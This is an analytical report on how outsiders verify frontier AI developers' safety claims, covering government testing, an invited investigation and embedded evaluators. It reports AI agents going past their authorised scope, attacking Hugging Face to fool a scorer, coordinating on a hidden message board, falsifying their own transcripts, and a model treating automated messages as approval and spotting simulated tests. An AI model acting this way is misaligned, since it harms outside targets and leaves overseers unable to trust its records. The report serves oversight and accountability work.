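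Employees may keep quiet even when the law protects them. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements never to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the story came out. Employees may also fear for their careers, or may know only their own team's work, so a lack of complaints does not show that nothing is wrong. Insiders help most when they tell investigators where to look, for instance by naming a log that a regulator can then demand.

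### Data centres seen from above

Satellite images can show how large a data centre is, when construction finishes and how much cooling equipment is on the roof. Analysts combine the images with building permits and electricity records to estimate the data centre's power supply, and from that the number of chips.

Outsiders can roughly estimate a site's computing capacity from its power supply. An H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 of them. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but might achieve 40 per cent of that in training. Over 90 days the site could therefore perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the threshold at which California's Act treats a model as a frontier model. This estimates only what the owner could do, since the owner might have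 used the chips to answer customers' questions during those 90 days instead.

Remote observation can sometimes catch a false statement about a data centre. In 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was running only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at its data centre there. An environmental group's aerial thermal images showed at least 33 giving off heat. The images checked a claim about pollution, but the heat from a chip doesn't show whether the model running on it is honest.

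Detailed electricity meter readings from the utility might give outsiders some grounds to question a company's claim that it had paused a large training run. When thousands of chips train a model together, they tend to work and pause at the same time, which makes power use swing in a way that serving customers usually does not. But during reinforcement learning, the model spends long stretches generating answers, which can look much like serving customers, and a company could smooth out the swings with batteries.

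Chip sales and export records have a similar limit. They may show that a company bought 100,000 chips, but not which models ran on them, and they leave out chips that the company rents. They could still support one kind of safety claim, that a small developer did not train a frontier-scale model in a given period. A developer with access to only 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which would make that claim believable. The records would not support the same claim from the largest developers, which have enough computing power to train several hidden models.

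## Government institutes that test by agreement

The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, can often test a closed model before release, with some of its safeguards switched off. But neither has a legal right to access unreleased models, so they can test one only if its developer agrees.

### From promises to agreements

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised the Biden administration that outside experts would help test their models before release. They also promised to publish reports on new models, and Fortune (2025) notes similar international pledges in 2024. Britain created UK AISI in 2023. At a summit at Bletchley Park that November, leading developers agreed in principle that governments should help test models before release.

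UK AISI and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. CAISI reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, according to MeriTalk. By the end of the year, UK AISI had published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The Trump administration later renegotiated the American agreements to fit its own priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. Meta was not among them. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

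| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced partners | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| What developers share | Models before release, in some cases with filters off and reasoning text visible | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards or none |
| Time before release | No fixed period announced | No fixed period announced |
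| Who sees the results | The developer and the British government, then the public through UK AISI's own reports and the developer's | The developer and other US agencies; the May announcement sets no rule for publication |

In practice, the agreements work more like case-by-case consent than standing consent, because a developer can still hold back a particular model. Without a minimum testing period, a developer can also allow only a few days, as happened when UK AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

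### The test of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was the company's first model to reach the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The public version uses classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous cyber activity. Before release, UK AISI tested the model with these classifiers switched off.

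UK AISI wanted to know whether Astra would attack systems outside the limits of its assignment. In July, agents in one of the institute's own tests had used live internet access to take unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI reported 19 such events, two involving its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that UK AISI ran entirely in simulation. Astra received a difficult hacking exercise on which earlier attempts had failed, along with internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra could not reach a real network, and other AI models generated the response to each of its commands. UK AISI looked in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on.

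Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but if the lower rate also held outside the simulation, an organisation running 10,000 such tasks without classifiers could expect about 40 attacks.

UK AISI published its own account on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of UK AISI's runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra's rate in OpenAI's card is 12 per cent, and the two figures may differ because UK AISI used different runs or counted attacks differently.

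OpenAI's card described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. That may well be true on OpenAI's own tests, but on UK AISI's test Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's summary of UK AISI's findings had no figures for the older models, so customers could not have learned this from it on release day. UK AISI may not have had the comparison ready by then, but its freedom to publish separately was clearly useful.

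No ordinary user could have obtained the 29.2 per cent result. Customers get Astra with the classifiers running, which can hide what the model would do without them, and they can't read its raw reasoning. Help Net Security reported that in many runs Astra asked for permission to attack, and an automatic message left the decision to the model. Astra sometimes treated this as approval even when it had reasoned that the message probably hadn't come from a person. Someone who saw only its actions might have thought it attacked because of a misunderstanding.

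The test's main weakness is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and was sometimes right. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be hurt, the results are much weaker evidence about real networks. But in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly concluded that parts of their environment were simulated and then attacked real targets. The test also could not measure how well OpenAI's classifiers work, so it doesn't show how often the public product would attack.

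### Results that arrive after release

UK AISI spent five months building a simulated company network for its next major test of OpenAI's models, and expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, broke in on all 12 attempts. That result implies, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 per cent on that network. The median attempt cost $168.

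Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the attacker: the models' safeguards were off, the network had automated protection but no security staff, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended.

OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The results came out on 1 December, about two weeks after the model went on sale, and the British prime minister received them before the public did. A test before release can therefore help the developer and the government prepare before customers know the results. Some delay is reasonable when the results might alert attackers, but a business deciding whether its network is safe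 would want them at least as early as its attackers could start using the model.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It had given UK AISI earlier Gemini models, but a Google spokesperson did not answer Fortune's questions about whether either government's institute had tested this one. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise of public transparency.

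In July, a parliamentarian asked the British government to assess whether Google had kept those commitments. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to keep their agreements and that UK AISI was in discussions with the major developers, as Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records. On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI released an open letter, first reported by TIME, in which 60 parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of violating its pledges. They complained that the report Google eventually published was minimal and lacked substantive detail about outside tests. One signatory, Baroness Kidron, argued in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) that voluntary promises work only if they are transparent, and that people need to know who tested a model and when.

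Google told Fortune (2025) that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It said that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, had undergone rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". But it also said that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with UK AISI only after the model's release in March.

Google's statement was accurate but incomplete. UK AISI did get the model, but for months nobody outside could tell whether the government had tested a product that people were already using, so the parliamentarians' complaint about secrecy was fair. It is less clear whether Google broke a promise by sharing the model late, because the Seoul commitments asked companies to consider outside evaluations where appropriate and set no deadline. A test after release can still find a danger in time to limit it, especially in a preview, but it can't protect the first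 users.

### The American request to withhold models

In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By September it had lost that position, at least temporarily. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations.

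Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them (summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, which is a legitimate concern with models that can break into well-protected networks. But the two countries' institutes had agreed less than two and a half years earlier to share access to models, and Britain had little say in how long the American review would take.

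On 12 October Britain's AI minister said UK AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The short interruption showed that a developer's agreement may not be enough for testing to continue when its home government objects.

### What voluntary access buys

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it gives testers better access. UK AISI says it can switch off developers' filters because it is a "trusted testing partner". Its director, Henry de Zoete, says similar relationships let it test the models with the largest jumps in ability. Developers can also help testers set up an unfamiliar model and can fix, before release, the problems testers find. A company that expects a fine might instead send every request through its lawyers and hand over the minimum.

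However, a legal duty to provide access need not end this kind of cooperation. Banks talk to their supervisors informally even though the supervisors can demand documents. The accident in July is a better argument for letting developers set some conditions, since a test that combines disabled safeguards with live internet access can do real harm. That risk justifies security requirements for the tester, but not letting the developer decide whether a test happens.

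The main drawback of testing by agreement is that the developer controls which models are tested and when. It can submit a model a week before release, when a bad result would be hard to act on, or submit most of its models and hold back the one it is worried about. An institute's published tests are therefore a poor guide to the models it hasn't tested.

An institute that depends on developers' goodwill may also hold back criticism, as some peacekeeping missions have. UK AISI's record so far is somewhat reassuring. It published unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra in September, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. But this is only one developer, and break-ins by its agents had put it under heavy public pressure to accept outside scrutiny at the time.

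### What an institute can do after a refusal

If a developer refuses access, UK AISI can test the public version after release, much as any customer can. It cannot fine the developer, demand its records or delay the release, but it can disclose the refusal. De Zoete acknowledged the lack of access to Mythos 5.1 in a letter to a parliamentary committee. The letter gave MPs a chance to press the company and the government. However, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained on 7 September that its July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

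The British government promised stronger protections in October, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (IT Pro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

CAISI's agreements are voluntary too, although a company may find it harder to refuse a government that can restrict its business in other ways. Earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Australia plans to require developers by law to allow independent evaluation of their models, under a regulator that could impose "significant penalties", according to Mayger (2026) in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*.

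## An invited investigation: METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

Developers can also invite outsiders to investigate after something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three researchers study an attack by its AI agents and gave them records that no customer could have obtained. It also chose the dates they could examine, agreed on the questions with them, and kept the right to remove non-public information from their report.

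### The attack and the invitation

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It launched tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that work on a task on their own) and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many found a place to leave each other messages. On 11 July, hundreds of agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and that OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

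OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, to analyse the agents' behaviour. OpenAI (2026) announced the work on 29 July, the day the two sides agreed terms. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood joined them on a contract with METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that they could describe the main terms, so most of what is known about the terms comes from their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

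### What the investigators could ask

The agreement limited them to seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use, only in testing, or never meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
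7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh. That question was reasonable because ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs may be impossible to exploit in the intended way, but the answer also puts some of the blame on the test.

The agreement excluded everything else, including:

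- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it
- earlier episodes in training, where agents had used unauthorised message boards since May
- the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July
- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances
- attacks on other targets that were not a step towards Hugging Face
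- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to a shared internal system that day, but the investigators could not check whether this had happened earlier. They also saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced that system and erased the messages on it. OpenAI attested that they had missed no critical step between 26 June and 6 July.

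### How two days became six

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators began on 29 July with about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected, and a partial copy of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, then the full message board late on the last day. In their first draft they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

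OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August, and this time they measured how much was missing from their transcripts. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three of those agents in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. If the investigation had ended there, it would have relied on transcripts that OpenAI had selected and that left out most of the attack.

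For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators then had about 1,300 transcripts in all, and could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their collection. That result implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that the collection included the agents that wrote at least 95 per cent of the messages. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, Wijk and colleagues estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

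The extra visits changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators had told OpenAI they would publish any doubts about missing data, which probably helped, because OpenAI could remove those doubts only by supplying more data.

They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. Such credits are less tempting than a fee, but the investigators still depended on OpenAI for the means to do the work. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had encrypted the model and said that its own researchers had no access either.

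### What they found

OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents used a message board. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the 700 with an earlier belief that only one or two agents had taken part.

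They also corrected the accepted explanation of the attack, that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. The agents' reasoning showed that, within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce the answers. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' main reason for the attack.

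At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained actions or results that an agent had falsified. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments in falsification, but could not rule out subtler cases. The transcripts were their main evidence, so people investigating an AI may have to check whether it has altered the record. The investigators also searched for agents that had tried to warn a person about the attack. Between three and six had considered doing so, but none had.

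OpenAI published its own account on the same day. The investigators had not seen it, and checking it was outside the terms of their investigation, so they never formally confirmed any of it. But their evidence is relevant to some of the company's public claims.

| OpenAI's claim | What the outsiders' evidence adds |
|---|---|
| Agents used unauthorised channels and broke into Hugging Face | Strong support from the agents' messages and reasoning |
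| A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible | About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on it, but only OpenAI's word supports what it intended |
| The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July | Support from the transcripts and from Hugging Face's account |
| Activity leading up to the attack began in May | Outside the agreed dates, though several OpenAI researchers told the investigators much the same |
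| OpenAI did not know for about a week that its agents had broken in | Outside the agreed questions |
| New monitoring and better isolation will help prevent another attack | Outside the agreed questions |

A customer or regulator would probably care most about the last claim. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names another outside adviser, the security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI engaged to validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not give a second opinion on that work. OpenAI also admitted failings that the investigators could not examine. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An admission like this is easier to believe than a claim of success, but outsiders can't tell whether it is complete.

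### An OpenAI model as the analyst

The investigators could not read all the evidence themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 150 hours to read one transcript of three million tokens, and roughly a century of full-time work to read 1,300 such transcripts. So the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could.

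GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues describe three problems with relying on it:

- It made mistakes. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. A search for falsified transcripts missed an agent that the investigators knew had falsified its own.
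- It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.
- It might have lied. The investigators noticed no case of this, but were not confident that they would have.

*Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) treats the investigation as a failed test of the idea that people could use AI to counter a rogue AI. That goes somewhat too far, since the AI analysis did uncover misconduct by other copies of the same model, and the investigators say they could not have done the work in the time without it. However, their method would be least reliable in the most dangerous case, where the models were deliberately protecting one another. Repeating some of the analysis with another company's model would reduce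 that risk. The investigators could also hide known examples of misconduct in the records and count how many the analysis missed.

### Was it a real investigation?

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, and others argued that the terms prevented a real investigation. Critics thought three people were too few for an incident of this size and asked why OpenAI had excluded the period when agents compromised its own systems. They objected that nobody outside OpenAI could experiment with the model responsible for most of the attack. They also doubted the report's independence, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the same people next time.

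OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it also commented on the structure, emphasis and tone. Chemical weapons inspectors, by contrast, have the final say on their own report. The private version that the investigators gave OpenAI had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used.

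The investigators had one useful protection: they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that was not acknowledged in the text. They stated that it had not. This statement is much more informative than an unexplained gap would be, but it doesn't cover evidence the investigators never saw.

Wijk and colleagues did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they acknowledge that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their main conclusions. They point out that OpenAI answered their questions during a busy period, shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and gave them access while its own investigation was still under way. They call the exercise an excellent precedent. The newsletter Platformer adds that OpenAI was not required to make this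 level of detail public.

The findings are embarrassing enough to show that OpenAI did not use its right to redact simply to protect its image, and without the invitation the public would probably still have the wrong explanation of the attack. But the critics are right that the terms ruled out the questions that matter most for preventing another attack. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), who has asked OpenAI whether it restricted the investigators' access, quotes an employee as saying that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. The investigators could not investigate that claim.

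A developer can also cite a limited investigation instead of releasing the evidence. When Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI to release logs, the company referred him to the METR and Redwood report, among other documents. He called the response insufficient.

### A full investigation, and how air-accident investigators get their evidence

METR had published a more ambitious proposal on 28 July, the day before it agreed to OpenAI's terms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log all incidents in which agents seriously misbehave, and to investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their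 users' intentions.

Under the proposal, the investigators would have complete transcripts and interviews with staff, much as they eventually did at OpenAI. They could also run every model involved to see whether it misbehaved again in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier examples. Ideally, the investigation would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation can establish basic facts sooner.

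The additional access could have helped explain why agents at OpenAI obeyed requests from strangers on the message board. A researcher there mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the behavior, but the terms did not allow the investigators to pursue this. With the training records, they could have looked for tasks that rewarded agents for following such requests. An ablation test could then have shown whether those tasks made a difference.

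The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, does not need a company's permission to pursue such a lead. The law requires it to investigate civil aircraft accidents, and the board decides what each investigation covers. Its investigators can enter the site, take the wreckage and flight recorders, and copy company records. If a company refuses to cooperate, the board can issue a subpoena, which a federal court can enforce.

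The NTSB still relies heavily on the companies involved, because they know the aircraft best. It makes the manufacturer and the airline "parties" to the investigation, and they supply engineers who work under the board's lead investigator. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them, and they need permission to release information from the investigation. They can check facts and propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members decide the probable cause. Under this model, OpenAI's engineers would still have explained the datasets, but OpenAI would not have set the dates or had the final say on redactions.

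The board keeps some information confidential, including cockpit sound recordings and, in most circumstances, trade secrets. US law also keeps the board's final reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fight the conclusions. A similar rule might make AI developers more candid, although victims would still need some way to get the underlying facts.

In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in mid-flight. Boeing became a party to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, but that June the company gave reporters investigative information without the board's permission. The board stopped sharing such information with Boeing and said it would subpoena the company to appear at a hearing. A private investigator who depends on a company's invitation could hardly have done that. But the board could not compel Boeing to produce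 evidence that did not exist. Boeing could find no record of employees opening the panel at the factory, and it had overwritten the security video.

AI logs can have similar gaps. OpenAI could not give the investigators exact timestamps for most of the agents' actions in the time available, and system resets had erased parts of the transcripts. A body like the NTSB would therefore need developers to preserve logs, training records and saved models before an incident, just as airlines must carry flight recorders. It could then order supervised tests of a model like the one OpenAI encrypted, on isolated computers if necessary.

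Explaining what it found would be harder. Air-accident investigators can usually examine a broken part with well-established methods, but nobody has a reliable way to trace a model's behaviour to its cause in training, and retraining a large model for an ablation test could be very expensive. Investigators could subpoena the training records, but they would probably still need help from the engineers who built the model to interpret them.

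## Evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices or systems for weeks or months. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators and give them about as much access as an employee has. The agreements OpenAI signed two months later fall short of that promise, though they go well beyond the few days of model testing that outsiders often got before.

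### The September pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman then promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

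"Employee-level access" is a vague term because companies also restrict what their own staff can open. METR defined it more usefully in October, proposing that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An employee who notices something odd in one training log can usually open the next log or ask the colleague who ran the training. An evaluator who has to request each log may wait days for it, and the company learns from the request what the evaluator finds suspicious.

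OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints since GPT-4, so the main new commitment in the pledge was access to the company's records and to the people who made them.

### What OpenAI signed

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describe the terms of their own agreements in some detail. "Unclear" in the table means that the public descriptions do not settle the point.

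| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | To find out whether models secretly work against their developer's controls | To find misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | To review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults | To monitor and debug training runs |
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
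| Staff | Six | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Models | Agreed models and checkpoints, some unreleased | Checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A handful, including at least one for internal use only | Models in training |
| Records | Relevant code, training data, rewards and available reasoning text | Transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected tests, many transcripts, safety cases | Unclear |
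| Costs | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Unclear | No fee; OpenAI covers computing power, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Approval of people | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may question | Unclear | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff | Unclear |
| Approval of requests | OpenAI may refuse on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access | OpenAI decides | Unclear |
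| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public material | Unclear |
| Disputes | Unclear | Unclear | First to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and a board committee | Unclear |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings, in a form still unclear | A report with no results on internal-only models | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

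Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo had argued that it needed employee-level access for truly independent scrutiny, according to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión de modelos*, but Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR's second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was still under discussion in mid-November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

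Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. That conclusion is hard to dispute on the published terms. He also points out that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's commitment.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company can dictate different terms to each evaluator. Some differences are reasonable, since a team that studies rewards needs different records from one that reviews safety tests. But there seems to be less reason for the rules on redactions or disputes to depend on what a team studies.

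Goodfire's work also differs in its main audience, OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. This may well make the models safer, but the work is closer to adding outside expertise to OpenAI's team than to checking a claim for the public.

The most serious restriction on Transluce is probably the ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose Transluce found that such a model often deceived people in tests. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the complete findings and could press the company to act. The public would get no results about that model, even if hundreds of employees relied on it every day. However, if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected Transluce's conclusions, Transluce may say so publicly.

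### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Apollo is to assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own controls or those of its successors:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

By early December the two sides were arguing in public about how much Apollo could examine. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Infobae's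 *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports Chen's statement that evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and could ask for more.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because a large training run can produce an enormous number of transcripts and still be one part of one model's training. Apollo could learn a lot from those transcripts about whether that run encouraged subversion, but it could not rule out the same problem in other parts of training or in other models. It would also learn little about what finished models did when OpenAI's staff used them. Apollo is due to work in two stages, so its access may widen later.

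Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, considered the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would still be useful to customers, because they would know that OpenAI's claims remained unverified. But neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, as Infobae notes, so outsiders cannot easily judge how restrictive the limits are.

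### How an employee's remark can reach the public

A staff attestation is a developer's formal confirmation of something its employees told an evaluator. Unlike hardware attestation, it involves no technical proof. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes and the two Infobae reports help to fill in, work roughly like this:

1. OpenAI chooses which employees may discuss confidential matters. Apollo can suggest names.
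2. Apollo talks to one of them. Formal conversations go on record, and Apollo must send any follow-up about confidential information through the company.
3. Suppose the employee says that a checkpoint tried to switch off a monitor and that the team carried on training it. Apollo may not publish this on the employee's word alone.
4. Apollo may publish the finding if it can establish it independently, for example from a training log.
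5. If it can't, it needs OpenAI's attestation. Once OpenAI confirms the information, Apollo may publish it.
6. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. It still may not publish what the employee told it.

OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential evidence at the end, so even a finding that Apollo established independently may appear without the evidence that supports it.

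Some check like this is sensible, because employees misremember things and repeat rumours. A formal confirmation also makes it hard for OpenAI to dismiss the statement later as one engineer's opinion. But the confirmation is still OpenAI's own claim about itself, so only the fourth step, in which Apollo finds other evidence, counts as verification.

OpenAI's refusal to confirm an employee's statement could mean that the statement was wrong, or that it was true but embarrassing or commercially secret. Apollo might then report only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement relevant to the first claim. Readers would at least know there was a gap and which conclusion it affected.

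The procedure could also discourage employees from talking. OpenAI knows which employees Apollo may question, and managers would probably learn from a request for attestation what one of them said. Someone with damaging information might prefer to keep quiet or go to the authorities through a whistleblower channel.

### What a clean report is worth when records are missing

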